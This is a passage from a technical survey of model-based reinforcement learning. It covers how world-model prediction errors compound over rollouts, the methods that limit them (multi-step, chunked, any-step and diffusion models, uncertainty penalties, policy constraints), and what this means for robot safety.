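Compounding error comes partly from an imperfect model and partly from using its inaccurate predictions as inputs for later steps. The methods in this section address the inaccurate inputs. Some models predict distant states directly from a real state, so they rarely or never use their own predictions as inputs. Others still do, but they were trained on such inputs.

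### Predicting every step from the real first state

Asadi and colleagues replace the one-step model with $H$ separate functions. The function $\hat T_1$ predicts the state after one action, $\hat T_2$ the state after a sequence of two actions, and so on up to $\hat T_H$. A rollout from a real state $s_1$ then follows

$$\hat s_{h+1} = \hat T_h(s_1, a_1, \dots, a_h), \qquad a_h \sim \pi(\cdot \mid \hat s_h), \qquad \hat s_1 = s_1$$

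In the staircase example, the delivery robot starts 4 metres from the edge. The policy draws "accelerate", and $\hat T_1$ predicts that the robot will be at 2.5 metres. Given that prediction, the policy draws "hold speed". A one-step model would continue from 2.5 metres, but $\hat T_2$ goes back to the real state at 4 metres and predicts the result of accelerating and then holding speed. If the first prediction was 10 centimetres off, that error doesn't enter the second one directly, but it can still affect it through the policy, which chose its second action based on the wrong position.

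Asadi and colleagues compare the two kinds of model by how wrong the predicted total reward over $H$ steps can be, for deterministic environments. Let $K_R$ be the most that the reward can change per unit of distance between states, and $\varepsilon_h$ the average error of a direct prediction $h$ steps ahead. If the one-step error $\varepsilon_1$ is the same throughout the rollout, their limits are

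$$\text{one-step: } K_R\,\frac{H(H-1)}{2}\,\varepsilon_1 \qquad\qquad \text{multi-step: } K_R\sum_{h=1}^{H-1}\varepsilon_h$$

The one-step limit grows with the square of the horizon, as in the simulation lemma, whereas an error in $\hat T_5$ affects only the one state that $\hat T_5$ predicts. With a one-step error of 1 centimetre and a horizon of 8, the one-step limit is 28 centimetres times $K_R$. If every direct prediction is also off by 1 centimetre, the multi-step limit is 7 centimetres times $K_R$. But if the error is 1 centimetre after one step, 2 after two and so on, the multi-step limit is also 28 centimetres times $K_R$. Direct prediction therefore has the lower limit when its error grows more slowly than linearly with the number of steps.

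To argue that it does, the paper splits the error on new data into the training error, a term for the amount of data and a term for the flexibility of the network. Only the last grows with $h$, because the input contains more actions. The limits become

$$\text{one-step: } \frac{H(H-1)}{2}\,(C_1 + C_2) \qquad\qquad \text{multi-step: } (H-1)\,C_1 + \frac{H(H-1)}{2}\,C_2$$

where $C_2$ comes from the action inputs and $C_1$ collects everything else. At 25 steps, the factor in front of $C_1$ falls from 300 to 24.

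This result assumes that the training error is the same for every $h$, which is doubtful because distant states are harder to learn. With three possible actions, there are three one-step action sequences but about 847 billion 25-step sequences, and the recordings contain hardly any of the 25-step ones. If each real step multiplies small differences by 1.1, then $\hat T_{25}$ also has to represent a function that multiplies them by almost 11.

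The multi-step proof also assumes that the policy takes the same actions in the true and predicted states, which removes the only way an early error could still affect later predictions. The one-step proof relies on a lemma that holds only if a step of the model never increases the distance between states. The comparison may therefore understate the advantage of direct prediction for unstable systems.

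The experiments used three standard tasks: balancing a pole on a cart (Cart Pole), swinging up a two-link arm (Acrobot) and landing a spacecraft (Lunar Lander). The agent drew its actions from its policy without using the model, but used the model to compute the critic's targets, each the average of five rollouts of up to eight steps. Averaged over 100 runs, the agent with the multi-step model did at least as well as the agent with the one-step model on every task. On Lunar Lander, the multi-step predictions were also more accurate at the longer horizons. Training $H$ functions takes $H$ times as much computation as training one, but rollouts take the same amount with either model, and the total running time never doubled.

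The functions can also be combined. An eight-step prediction can come from $\hat T_8$ alone, from $\hat T_1$ applied eight times, or from any other sequence of functions whose steps add up to eight, which makes 128 routes. In a preliminary test on Acrobot, averaging the predictions from several routes was more accurate than using $\hat T_8$ alone or $\hat T_1$ eight times.

In random environments, a deterministic multi-step model predicts an average outcome, as Schmidhuber's early networks did. Asadi and colleagues tried a small maze game in which the agent must avoid a ghost that moves at random. The model predicted that the ghost would stay where it was, the average of its possible moves. To fix this, they trained several functions for each horizon and learned a probability for each function. They tested this only two steps ahead, where it clearly helped the agent.

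### Fewer, longer steps

*Learning Accurate Long-term Dynamics for Model-based Reinforcement Learning* (2020) points out that a direct model's size depends on the horizon, and that a model trained to predict the $n$th state generally doesn't predict the states in between. A compromise is to predict a moderate number of steps ahead directly, then repeat from the predicted state.

*Scalable Offline Model-Based RL with Action Chunks* (Park, Park and colleagues, 2025) presents MAC, a system that learns entirely from recorded data. Its model takes a chunk of ten actions and predicts the state ten steps later, along with the discounted sum of the rewards along the way, so a 100-step rollout takes ten calls. The policy also works in chunks. A network trained to imitate the recordings proposes several chunks, and the system picks the one with the highest estimated value. As a result, the model rarely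 has to predict the results of actions unlike those it trained on.

Park and colleagues trained models with chunks of 1, 5, 10 and 25 actions and compared their errors along a recorded run of 100 steps. Longer chunks led to much less accumulated error, while the one-step model diverged. On the harder of two cube-moving tasks, the agent never succeeded without chunks, but on both tasks it did worse when the chunks were too long. They attribute this decline to the difficulty of predicting the result of a long sequence of actions at once.

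The table gives success rates on the longest tasks, some of which take up to 3,000 steps.

| Task | MAC | Best other model-based method | Best model-free method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arranging eight cubes | 30% | 0% | 19% |
| 4-by-5 puzzle | 99% | 1% | 91% |
| Humanoid robot in a giant maze | 0% | 0% | 82% |

One of the methods that failed on all three tasks also had a chunk model but used it only for planning, so the longer steps were not enough by themselves. They stop helping in the maze, where the motion changes abruptly when feet hit the ground and the errors still build up too fast.

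The missing intermediate states matter more for safety than for reward. If a robot arm hits a glass in the fourth step of a ten-step chunk but ends in the right place, the predicted end state looks fine. A designer could train the model to predict the chunk's total cost, just as MAC predicts its total reward, but the rollout would still not show when the collision happened. The policy also commits to all ten actions at the start, so an imagined agent can't react to a danger that appears halfway through.

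### Any-step models

An any-step model keeps the intermediate states. It takes an action sequence of any length up to a maximum stride $m$, so one network replaces Asadi and colleagues' $H$ functions. *ADM-v2* (Lin, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) improves an earlier version that fed the starting state into a recurrent network again at every step. *ADM-v2* instead uses an encoder to turn the starting state into the network's initial memory. The network then receives only actions, and a decoder predicts the state and reward from its memory at each step. The training loss covers every stride from 1 to $m$.

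Beyond $m$ steps, the model has to start again from its own prediction, so errors still compound, but far less often than in a one-step model. Over a rollout of 1,000 steps, a model with a stride of 8 re-encodes a predicted state 124 times, while a one-step model takes a predicted state as input 999 times.

Lin and colleagues derive a condition similar to the break-even point above. Their limit on the error in predicted return is lower than a one-step model's if the largest error at any stride stays below $(1-\gamma^m)/(1-\gamma)$ times the one-step error. For $m = 8$ and $\gamma = 0.99$, that factor is 7.7. On recordings of a simulated one-legged hopper, they found strides that met the condition. However, they tested it using ordinary prediction errors, while the theorem defines error as how far the predicted and true probability distributions fail to overlap.

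Full-length rollouts are a hard test because the simulated robots in this benchmark run for up to 1,000 steps. The scores below are averages over 12 sets of recordings, on a scale where 100 is expert performance.

| Model used to train the policy | Short rollouts | Full-length rollouts |
|---|---|---|
| Ensemble of one-step models | 70.3 | 36.5 |
| Original any-step model | 81.0 | 56.4 |
| ADM-v2 | not reported | 87.6 |

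The best earlier method in the comparison, which used short rollouts, scored 83.7. In tests of different rollout lengths on four of the data sets, only ADM-v2 improved consistently as rollouts grew longer. The original any-step model did well with short rollouts but got worse quickly as they lengthened, so reducing the number of restarts does not guarantee a useful long rollout. Part of ADM-v2's score may also come from its penalty for uncertain predictions, which the next section covers.

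### Practising on the model's own mistakes

The other approach keeps the one-step model and changes its training. Normally the model trains only on recorded states, which is called *teacher forcing*. Talvitie in 2014 and Venkatraman and colleagues in 2015 also used the model's own predicted states as training inputs, a method known as hallucination. The target is still the real next state.

Suppose the delivery robot moved at constant speed from 2.5 metres to 1.0 metre, but the model had predicted 2.6 for the first position. Hallucination adds a training example in which the robot goes from 2.6 to 1.0. In the version used by *A Multi-step Loss Function for Robust Learning of the Dynamics* (2024), the network learns to predict the change from its own last prediction to the next real state, here −1.6 metres instead of −1.5, and so learns to correct its earlier errors during a rollout.

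The correction can make the model less accurate when the robot really is at 2.6 metres, since a real robot there would end up at 1.1. A model given only the current state can't tell a real 2.6 from a mistaken one, so it learns a compromise between the two cases. A model that is also given the preceding states has a better chance of telling them apart.

Li, Krause and Hutter (2025), in *Robotic World Model*, combine a long history with this kind of training. Their recurrent network reads 32 recorded observations and actions, which cover 0.64 seconds, and predicts the next observation. It adds the prediction to its history, takes the next recorded action and predicts again, eight times in all. The loss compares each prediction with the recording:

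$$\mathcal{L} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{k=1}^{N}\alpha^k\Big[L_o(o'_{t+k}, o_{t+k}) + L_c(c'_{t+k}, c_{t+k})\Big]$$

Here $N = 8$, $o'$ is the predicted observation, and $o$ is the recorded one. The second term compares predicted and recorded contacts, such as which feet touch the ground. With $\alpha = 1$, all eight steps count equally. The gradient passes back through all eight predictions, so training adjusts the first prediction partly for its effect on the eighth. Teacher forcing is the special case $N = 1$.

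The researchers compared prediction errors on simulated robot arms, four-legged robots and humanoids. Their model had the lowest error in every environment, well below that of the same network trained with teacher forcing. Dreamer's recurrent state-space model did about as well when they trained it the same way as their own model, so the training scheme mattered more than the choice between these two networks. Memory also seems to matter, since a plain network without recurrence, given the same history and training, built up errors much faster, especially when the researchers added noise.

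Larger values of $N$ improved long predictions further but made training much slower. The steps must be computed in order, whereas teacher forcing can process them all in parallel. For transformers, the chain of gradients needed more memory than the graphics processor had.

During policy training, the rollouts ran for 100 steps, or two seconds. From the 33rd step on, every observation in the 32-step window was a prediction, which never happens when the model is trained over eight steps. In tests on recorded motion from ANYmal D, a four-legged robot, the predictions still stayed close to the real motion well beyond eight steps.

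Li and colleagues trained policies to follow speed commands inside the model, then ran them without further training on the real ANYmal D and on a Unitree G1 humanoid. The robots followed the commands and kept their balance when disturbed. On the real robot, their policy and one trained with Proximal Policy Optimization in a detailed physics simulator both scored 0.90 for following commands. The world-model method needed 6 million simulated steps instead of 250 million, but its total training time was 55 minutes instead of 10. The researchers add that their method still generally falls short of well-tuned model-free learning.

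The data for the world model came from a simulator, and policies for similar tasks generated some of it. The transfer therefore shows that a learned copy of a simulator can be good enough to train a walking robot, but not that a robot can safely collect the data for such a model by itself.

### Generating the whole trajectory at once

A *diffusion model* starts with random noise and removes it in several passes until a plausible sample remains. When the sample is a whole trajectory, the model refines all its states together instead of using each finished prediction as the input for the next.

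*Diffusion World Model* (Ding, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) used this to compute critic targets from recorded data. Given a state, an action and a desired return, the model generates the following states and rewards in one call of three passes. The researchers compared it with one-step models on nine sets of recordings from simulated walking and running robots, using three learning algorithms. On a scale where 1 is expert performance, the average score was 0.446 with one-step models and 0.643 with the diffusion model, a gain of 44%. On most tasks, one-step models did best with rollouts of one or two steps, while the diffusion model's scores held up even at 31 steps.

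The gain was about 85% for an algorithm that keeps the policy close to the recorded actions, but only 14% for one that penalizes model uncertainty. Such a penalty may already prevent much of the damage from compounding errors. The diffusion model gave no clear advantage over learning without a model. With one algorithm it scored 0.679, compared with 0.693 without a model, and with another it scored 0.641, compared with 0.601.

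The design has a more serious drawback for safe policy learning. The policy influences at most the first action, and the rest of the trajectory follows the behaviour in the recordings. If the delivery robot's policy would accelerate again in the second step, the generated future may not show it. To make up for mediocre recordings, Ding and colleagues also usually set the model to generate trajectories with higher returns than those in the data, which makes it a poor source of warnings. The model could perhaps be set to generate trajectories with low returns or high costs instead, but they did not test this.

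*Imagine-2-Drive* (Garg and Krishna, 2024) uses a diffusion world model called DiffDreamer, which takes a planned path and the current and past images from a car's front camera, and generates the next nine images together. A separate output predicts the reward. The policy is also a diffusion model, so it can propose distinct options, such as passing a slow car on the left or on the right. The policy trains on the world model's predictions, and training alternates between the two as the car gathers new experience in the driving simulator CARLA.

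DiffDreamer's generated images were much closer to real ones than DreamerV3's, with a Fréchet video distance of 130 compared with 324. However, the method still has to predict repeatedly. In each step of policy training, the model generates nine images, but the imagined car moves forward only one step. The policy then plans a new path from the predicted state, and the model predicts again. DiffDreamer started from a video model trained on about 1,700 hours of driving, so generating nine images at a time may not be why its images were better.

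### Does better prediction mean fewer accidents?

Of these studies, only Garg and Krishna's compares safety violations between agents with different world models. They counted infractions, meaning collisions and lane departures. They also tested DreamerV3 with the new diffusion policy, which separates the effect of the policy from that of the world model.

| World model | Policy | Successful runs | Infractions per km | Share of route completed |
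|---|---|---|---|---|
| DreamerV3 | Standard | 63.3% | 1.52 | 67.5% |
| DreamerV3 | Diffusion | 83.3% | 0.97 | 75.1% |
| DiffDreamer | Diffusion | 83.3% | 0.70 | 82.1% |

With the same type of policy, the system with the more accurate world model had 28% fewer infractions per kilometre. Changing the policy had reduced the rate more, from 1.52 to 0.97. The evidence for the world model's effect is also thin. Both systems with the diffusion policy succeeded in 25 of 30 runs (ten scenarios with three random seeds each). Since a successful run has no infractions, the difference in their rates comes from at most five runs per system.

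The task was also easy in that the policy only had to steer. The car drove at a constant 7 kilometres per hour among vehicles moving at 1 to 5, so the policy never had to decide when to brake.

In the other studies, reward and safety partly overlap. An agent earns more on Cart Pole by keeping the pole up longer, and a simulated hopper that falls stops collecting reward, so higher scores on such tasks probably reflect some avoided falls. But Asadi and colleagues, Ding and colleagues, and Lin and colleagues report returns without a separate count of failures, and Park and colleagues report whether the agent completed its task. An agent could improve on any of these measures by moving faster or finishing more often, without having fewer accidents.

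A clearer test would be to train the same constrained agent with two models that differ only in how they learned to predict, then count violations during and after training. Lower average error might not reduce violations much, because the average comes mostly from ordinary steps and a policy can learn to reach the unusual ones. Li and colleagues saw this in their own system when they let a policy keep learning in a simulated version of the robot's environment while the world model updated on the new data. The policy often exploited small errors in the model and became overconfident. It caused more than 20 failures on average, so they did not try this on the real robot.

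## When should an agent stop trusting its predictions?

Researchers call it *model exploitation* when a policy learns to take advantage of its model's errors, as Li, Krause and Hutter's did. Training inside a model favours actions with high predicted returns, whether those actions are good or the model overestimates them. Underestimates do less damage because the policy avoids the actions they affect. The policy therefore drifts towards states where the model overestimates returns, and an error that hardly matters on average can determine what the agent does.

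### A ledge that the model misses

Suppose the delivery robot can cross a loading yard by two routes. The detour has a return of 8. On the shortcut, the robot falls off a ledge, for a return of −20. The training data come from a policy that took the shortcut on only 1 trip in 200, and the model has wrongly learned that the ground there is flat. It predicts a return of 10 for the shortcut.

| Policy | Trips by the shortcut | Average error in the predicted return | True average return |
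|---|---|---|---|
| The one that collected the data | 0.5% | 0.15 | 7.86 |
| The one trained in the model | 100% | 30 | −20 |

The model appears very accurate on the recorded trips. But during training the agent compares 10 with 8 and picks the shortcut every time, so the average error grows 200-fold even though the model hasn't changed.

*Deep SPI* (Delgrange, Avalos and Röpke, 2025) formally describes how a world model can be wrong about regions that its training data rarely covers. The policy that collects the data almost never takes the action that leads to a bad region, so the region barely affects the training loss. The model can then assign a reward of 20 to a state there whose true reward is negative, and the policy that is optimal in the model always takes the action that leads to that region.

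Random errors cause a milder form of the same effect. If 100 actions are all worth 8 and the predictions have independent errors with a standard deviation of 1, the highest prediction will average about 10.5.

An agent that keeps acting in the real world eventually corrects such a mistake, but in the ledge example it has to fall to do so. If the agent learns only from fixed recordings, it never corrects the mistake.

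### Short rollouts from real states

Shorter rollouts give errors less time to build up. *When to Trust Your Model* (Janner, Fu and colleagues, 2019) introduced MBPO, which SMBPO extends. MBPO starts many *branched rollouts* from states the agent visited in the real environment and runs each for $k$ steps, instead of simulating whole episodes.

Their analysis shows why predicting whole episodes is a problem. With $\gamma = 0.99$, rewards of at most 1 and a model that misplaces 1% of the probability at each step, the highest possible return is 100, but the bound for full rollouts allows the predicted return to exceed the true one by up to 198. This is the case even if the policy has not changed since it collected the data.

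For branched rollouts they prove

$$J(\pi) \ge J_{\text{branch}}(\pi) - 2r_{\max}\left[\frac{\gamma^{k+1}\varepsilon_\pi}{(1-\gamma)^2} + \frac{\gamma^k\varepsilon_\pi}{1-\gamma} + \frac{k\,\varepsilon_{m'}}{1-\gamma}\right]$$

Here $J_{\text{branch}}$ is the return under the branched scheme, and $\varepsilon_{m'}$ is the model's error on the states that the new policy visits. The term $\varepsilon_\pi$ measures how far the new policy's action probabilities are from those of the old policy, which collected the data. The first two terms of the bound exist because the rollouts start from states that the old policy visited, and they shrink as the rollouts get longer. The last term grows with every step taken in the model.

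The first two terms add up to $\gamma^k\varepsilon_\pi/(1-\gamma)^2$, which gives a simple rule. Going from $k$ to $k+1$ steps improves the bound exactly when

$$\gamma^k\,\varepsilon_\pi > \varepsilon_{m'}$$

An engineer can measure the model's error $\varepsilon_m$ on the old policy's data, but usually not its error $\varepsilon_{m'}$ on the new policy's data. Without further assumptions, Janner and colleagues can only replace $\varepsilon_{m'}$ with $\varepsilon_m + 2\varepsilon_\pi$. That sum is always larger than $\varepsilon_\pi$, so the best rollout length is zero, which means the agent should not use the model at all.

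To get a more realistic figure, they trained a model on one policy's data, then measured its error as they continued to improve the policy. The error rose as the policy moved away from the one that produced the data, but more slowly when the model had more data. They therefore suggest estimating $\varepsilon_{m'}$ as $\varepsilon_m$ plus a measured slope times $\varepsilon_\pi$. The best rollout length is very sensitive to this slope. With $\gamma = 0.99$, $\varepsilon_m = 0.02$ and $\varepsilon_\pi = 0.1$, it is 69 steps for a slope of 0.3, 11 steps for 0.7 and zero for 0.8.

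Even at 69 steps, the bound allows a gap of about 1,690 between branched and true returns, so it indicates which way to adjust the length but guarantees nothing about the result. A model's error can also rise gently over small policy changes and then jump when the policy starts to use the shortcut, and the slope would not predict that jump.

In the MBPO experiments, the best schedule for a simulated one-legged hopper lengthened the rollouts from 1 step to 15 during training, but a fixed length of 1 kept much of the benefit. The policy could still learn from 200-step rollouts, though less well than from short ones. At 500 steps, the model was too inaccurate for the policy to learn. On a four-legged robot, MBPO did as well after 300,000 real steps as Soft Actor-Critic did after 3 million.

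Janner and colleagues also looked for model exploitation and did not find it. On the hopper, the model's predicted returns closely tracked real returns, and in the other environments it tended to underestimate them. This is good evidence that short rollouts protect the average return. But a fall once in a thousand episodes would hardly change that average, so the comparison could not have revealed it.

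### Relying on the critic or on the model

As with value expansion, a shorter rollout relies less on the model and more on the critic. Sikchi, Zhou and Held (2020), in *Learning Off-Policy with Online Planning*, analyse this for an agent that searches for the best $H$ actions in its model, adding the critic's value for the last state. They bound how far its return falls short of the optimum:

$$J^* - J \le \frac{2}{1-\gamma^H}\left[\varepsilon_m\Big(R_{\max}\sum_{t=0}^{H-1} t\,\gamma^t + H\gamma^H V_{\max}\Big) + \frac{\varepsilon_p}{2} + \gamma^H\varepsilon_v\right]$$

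The critic's values lie between 0 and $V_{\max}$ and are off by at most $\varepsilon_v$, and $\varepsilon_p$ is the agent's loss from imperfect search. The sum includes the factor $t$ because a reward $t$ steps ahead depends on $t$ predicted transitions.

The table shows the bound for two invented settings with $\gamma = 0.99$, rewards up to 1, values up to 20 and a perfect search. In each cell, the first number comes from the critic's error and the second from the model's error.

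| $H$ | Poor critic ($\varepsilon_v = 5$), accurate model ($\varepsilon_m = 0.001$) | Good critic ($\varepsilon_v = 0.1$), less accurate model ($\varepsilon_m = 0.01$) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 990 + 4 = 994 | 19.8 + 39.6 = 59.4 |
| 5 | 194 + 4.3 = 198 | 3.9 + 42.8 = 46.6 |
| 10 | 94.6 + 4.7 = 99.3 | 1.9 + 46.7 = 48.6 |
| 25 | 35.0 + 5.8 = 40.8 | 0.7 + 58.0 = 58.7 |
| 50 | 15.3 + 7.5 = 22.9 | 0.3 + 75.5 = 75.8 |
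| 100 | 5.8 + 10.6 = 16.3 | 0.1 + 105.6 = 105.7 |

Looking 100 steps ahead is better than any shorter horizon in the table when the critic is poor, but about 5 steps is best when the critic is good. Most of these figures exceed 20, the highest possible return, so they are useful only for comparing rows. Sikchi and colleagues expect the poor-critic case early in training, when there is little data and the critic's errors are likely to dominate. Ni and colleagues' success with very long rollouts also fits this case, since their critic greatly overestimated later rewards.

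The trade-off depends on $V_{\max}$. If the critic's values could reach 100, the most that rewards of 1 can add up to, the model's share of the bound would be 19.8 in the first setting and 198 in the second at every horizon. A longer horizon would then always look better, because the bound uses the same error limit for every state, even though a real model becomes less accurate the further the rollout moves from the data.

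### How to measure disagreement

Most methods that adjust trust from state to state use an ensemble of networks. *Offline Robotic World Model* (Li, Krause and Hutter, 2025) measures uncertainty as the variance of the networks' mean predictions. When five networks predicted the motion of the four-legged robot ANYmal D, this variance rose along a rollout and closely tracked the rise in true prediction error.

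A variance of means ignores how much noise each network expects. Frauenknecht, Eisele and colleagues (2024), in *Trust the Model Where It Trusts Itself*, compare the full distributions. An older measure adds up the Kullback–Leibler divergence between each network's prediction and the mixture of all of them, but for Gaussians this has no exact formula and is slow to compute at every imagined step. They instead compare the networks in pairs. For networks $e$ and $f$ with Gaussian predictions $\mathcal N_e$ and $\mathcal N_f$, they construct a Gaussian $\mathcal N_{ef}$ between the two and compute

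$$D_{ef} = \tfrac12\,\mathrm{KL}(\mathcal N_e\,\|\,\mathcal N_{ef}) + \tfrac12\,\mathrm{KL}(\mathcal N_f\,\|\,\mathcal N_{ef})$$

The uncertainty $u$ is the average of $D_{ef}$ over all pairs of networks. If two networks predict a single number with the same standard deviation $\sigma$, $D_{ef}$ reduces to $(\mu_e-\mu_f)^2/(8\sigma^2)$, so the same difference between their means adds less to $u$ when $\sigma$ is larger.

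The next table applies three measures to two networks that predict the delivery robot's distance from the stairs in metres. The third measure, the largest standard deviation that any network predicts, comes from MOPO, a method for learning from recordings.

| Predictions of the two networks | Variance of the means | Pairwise divergence | Largest predicted standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 ± 0.1 and 1.0 ± 0.1 | 0 | 0 | 0.1 |
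| 1.0 ± 0.1 and 2.0 ± 0.1 | 0.25 | 12.5 | 0.1 |
| 1.0 ± 0.5 and 2.0 ± 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

In the second row, the networks make conflicting predictions, each with high confidence. This is the clearest sign of missing data, but the last measure is no higher than when the predictions agree.

### Stopping rollouts where the networks disagree

Frauenknecht and colleagues object to schedules like MBPO's because such schedules rely on the model improving equally everywhere. Their algorithm, MACURA, sets the length of each rollout separately. It starts many rollouts from stored real states and computes $u$ at every step. If $u$ is below a threshold $\kappa$, the step goes into the training data. Otherwise MACURA discards the step and ends that rollout.

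To set the threshold, the program finds the value of $u$ that 95% of the rollouts stay below after their first step, averages this value over all the rounds so far, and multiplies the average by a factor $\xi$, the only setting that the researchers tuned for each task. No rollout exceeds 10 steps, because even small errors add up. If the model misplaces 1% of the probability at each step, the researchers' bound on the error in the return is 1.0 over 10 steps, when the return is at most 9.6, but 5.5 over 25 steps, when the return is at most 22.2.

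On simulated robots, MACURA learned much faster than MBPO in most tasks, especially with the humanoid and the four-legged ant, and often ended with higher returns than Soft Actor-Critic. Part of the gain came from better exploration, because MACURA added random noise to its real actions in the main comparison and MBPO did not. Without this noise, MACURA did substantially worse on the humanoid.

A high threshold $\xi$ destabilised learning, as one would expect if the policy exploits the model, but so did a low one. Frauenknecht and colleagues suggest that a low threshold leaves only a narrow set of imagined steps, and the critic then overfits to them.

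MACURA's threshold is relative, which is a drawback for safety. If the model is poor everywhere, $\kappa$ is high, and most first steps still pass. This is deliberate early in training, when rough predictions are enough to learn a first policy, but they may not be enough to keep a robot from falling off a ledge. Ending a rollout also carries no penalty. The policy gets no imagined experience beyond that point and relies on the critic's estimate instead.

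### Subtracting a penalty for uncertainty

Yu, Thomas and colleagues (2020), in *MOPO*, leave the rollout length alone and change the reward:

$$\tilde r(s,a) = \hat r(s,a) - \lambda_u\,u(s,a)$$

The gap between predicted and true return is exactly a discounted sum over the imagined steps. Each term is the difference between the average true value of the model's next states and that of the real next states. If $u$ is never smaller than the model's error and $\lambda_u$ is large enough to convert that error into value, the penalised return in the model is never higher than the true return. A policy with a high penalised return must therefore also have a high true return.

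The learned policy provably does at least as well as any other policy, minus twice the total penalty that the other policy would incur in the model. It should therefore roughly match the policy that collected the data, because the model is accurate in the states that policy visits. It can do better by leaving those states when the gain is worth the risk.

The $\lambda_u$ in the proof is very large. For rewards up to 1 and $\gamma = 0.99$, it is 99, so an error of 0.01 lowers the reward by 0.99, almost the largest reward for a step. In practice, the researchers tuned $\lambda_u$ and replaced the guaranteed error bound with the largest predicted standard deviation, which is not guaranteed to bound the error. *Deep Reinforcement Learning*, a 2026 text, presents this penalised reward as the general form of such methods, but describes $u$ as ensemble disagreement, which fits later versions better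 than the original.

MOPO had the highest score, ahead of MBPO, on all three data sets that mixed good and bad behaviour. On data from a half-trained policy, however, it scored 17.8 for a two-legged walker, compared with 81.3 for the best model-free method. It did well on tasks that required new behaviour. It learned to make a simulated half-cheetah jump from recordings of it running, with a return of 4,017. The best recorded episode had a return of 1,809 when scored with the reward for jumping.

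Li and colleagues applied the same kind of penalty to ANYmal D, using the variance of means, and showed that the useful range for the penalty weight $\lambda_u$ can be narrow. At 0.5 or less, the policy earned high rewards in the model, but outside the model the robot collided with things or could not walk. At 2 or more, the robot stood still or barely moved. A value of 1 worked well, but finding it required tests outside the model, and on a real robot a test with too small a penalty could end in a fall.

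Suppose the total uncertainty in the loading yard is 1 on the shortcut and 0.1 on the detour. The robot chooses the detour once the penalty weight $\lambda_u$ exceeds $2/0.9 \approx 2.2$. But if all the networks confidently predict flat ground and the uncertainty is 0.1 on both routes, no penalty weight makes the robot choose the detour.

Yu and colleagues contrast their gradual penalty with MOReL, a method from the same year that ends the imagined episode when uncertainty passes a fixed threshold. They see an advantage in the penalty because it lets the policy take a few risky steps and then return to familiar states. That is reasonable when a mistake only lowers the reward, but a fixed threshold is safer when a risky step can lead to an irrecoverable state.

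### Limiting how far the policy can move

Deep SPI restricts the change in the policy instead of the rollout or the reward. If the new policy behaves much like the one that collected the data, it will visit much the same states, and the model's average error there stays meaningful. Delgrange and colleagues require that, for every action in every state,

$$2 - C \;\le\; \frac{\pi_{\text{new}}(a\mid s)}{\pi_{\text{old}}(a\mid s)} \;\le\; C$$

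with $C$ between 1 and 2. If $C$ is 1.1, an action with a probability of 0.5% can rise to at most 0.55% in one update. The robot in the loading yard would need 49 such updates before it took the shortcut half the time. Meanwhile it would go on collecting data on the shortcut, and the model could learn about the ledge.

Let $D$ be the largest ratio between new and old probabilities. For episodic tasks, Delgrange and colleagues prove that the gap between a policy's true return and its return in the model is at most

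$$\bar T\,\frac{L_R/\gamma + K_V L_P}{1/D - \gamma}$$

where $\bar T$ is the old policy's average episode length, and $L_R$ and $L_P$ are the model's average errors in reward and next state on the old policy's data. The number $K_V$ reflects how sharply values change between neighbouring states. A second theorem follows from this: the true improvement is at least the improvement in the model, minus a term made up of the same errors.

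The denominator is positive only if $D$ is below $1/\gamma$. With $\gamma = 0.99$, no action's probability can rise by more than about 1% of its current value per update, so 459 updates are needed instead of 49. The bound becomes very loose near that limit. Compared with its value at $D = 1$, it is about twice as large at $D = 1.005$ and about nine times as large at $D = 1.009$.

The practical algorithm enforces the limit only loosely, using the clipped objective of Proximal Policy Optimization, which removes the incentive to move further once a ratio leaves the permitted range. The algorithm also lowers an action's advantage by the model's error on that step. This penalty resembles MOPO's, but it uses the error measured on real steps instead of an estimate.

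On 57 Atari games with added randomness, DeepSPI did better overall than ordinary Proximal Policy Optimization and predicted the next state more accurately than a comparable method without the restriction. But in those runs the policy learned from real steps, and the model was used only to improve the internal state. The theorem on improvement describes a policy trained on imagined trajectories. When the researchers trained the policy that way, it learned sensible behaviour in several games but had a lower median score than the other methods.

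"Safe" here means the return should not drop much from one update to the next. A policy that already falls off the ledge on 1 trip in 200 can keep doing so and still meet this condition.

### Dangers missing from all the data

Networks with the same design and training recordings can make the same wrong prediction, so disagreement between them does not reveal every gap in the data. This is likely with driving data, because nearly all of it shows people driving safely. Yang, Chitta and colleagues (2025) found in *ReSim* that video models trained only on such recordings tend to predict safe outcomes for dangerous actions. An earlier model called Vista, given a steering command that should have taken the car off the road, generated a video that did not follow the command.

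If a model's training data has no examples of a car leaving the road, a policy trained in that model could learn that reckless steering has no consequences. The predictions of five copies of the model might well agree, since all five lack those examples. The paper did not test ensembles, so this last point is an inference.

To remedy this, they added dangerous driving from the simulator CARLA, where crashes do no harm. One program drove well, while another picked its steering and speed at random. The simulator supplied 88,000 clips of 4.9 seconds each, alongside 85,000 real clips with recorded actions and 4 million from online driving videos. Only about 2% of all the clips were simulated.

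The researchers then tested the models on 540 real scenes from a data set not used in training, and measured how far the car's path in the predicted video differed from the real path.

| Video | No action given | Safe recorded action given |
|---|---|---|
| Vista | 5.68 | 1.89 |
| ReSim without simulated clips | 1.47 | 1.18 |
| ReSim | 1.13 | 0.86 |
| Real video, for reference | 0.58 | 0.58 |

The simulated clips reduced the error by about a quarter, even for ordinary driving. Dangerous actions have no real recording to compare with, so Yang and colleagues asked people which model's videos looked more realistic and followed the commanded path better. ReSim received the most votes on both counts. This shows that it follows dangerous commands more faithfully than the other models, but not whether it predicts collisions correctly.

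Simulated data can only include hazards somebody thought to simulate. *Rethinking World Models for Safety-Critical Embodied Systems* notes that better calibration cannot recover a hazard the model has no way to represent. Even for hazards it can represent, good calibration on average is not enough, because a model can be right about 99% of plans and wrong about the one the agent selects. The survey by Wang and colleagues notes that the relevant predictions are those for the selected plans, and that selection favours the most attractive predictions.

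### States that serve the task but not safety

A model can also fail to represent a danger that appears in the data, because an internal state that is sufficient for predicting reward may leave out information needed for safety.

Suppose a delivery robot passes a doorway. On 1 trip in 100, it has seen someone go in, and that person will step out in front of it. The reward is the distance covered, which is the same either way, so the model's internal state omits that someone went in. If the model predicts collision risk from this state, it gives 1% on every trip.

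If a model's state omits the fact that distinguishes a dangerous trip from a safe one, its predicted 1% risk of collision can be correct on average, and every network in an ensemble that uses this state can agree on it. With a risk limit of 5%, the robot drives past at full speed on every trip and hits someone once in 100 trips. If the state had kept the fact, the robot could have slowed down on that one trip and lost almost no reward. Penalizing disagreement or shortening the rollout would not help, because the model is not uncertain about anything that its state can express.

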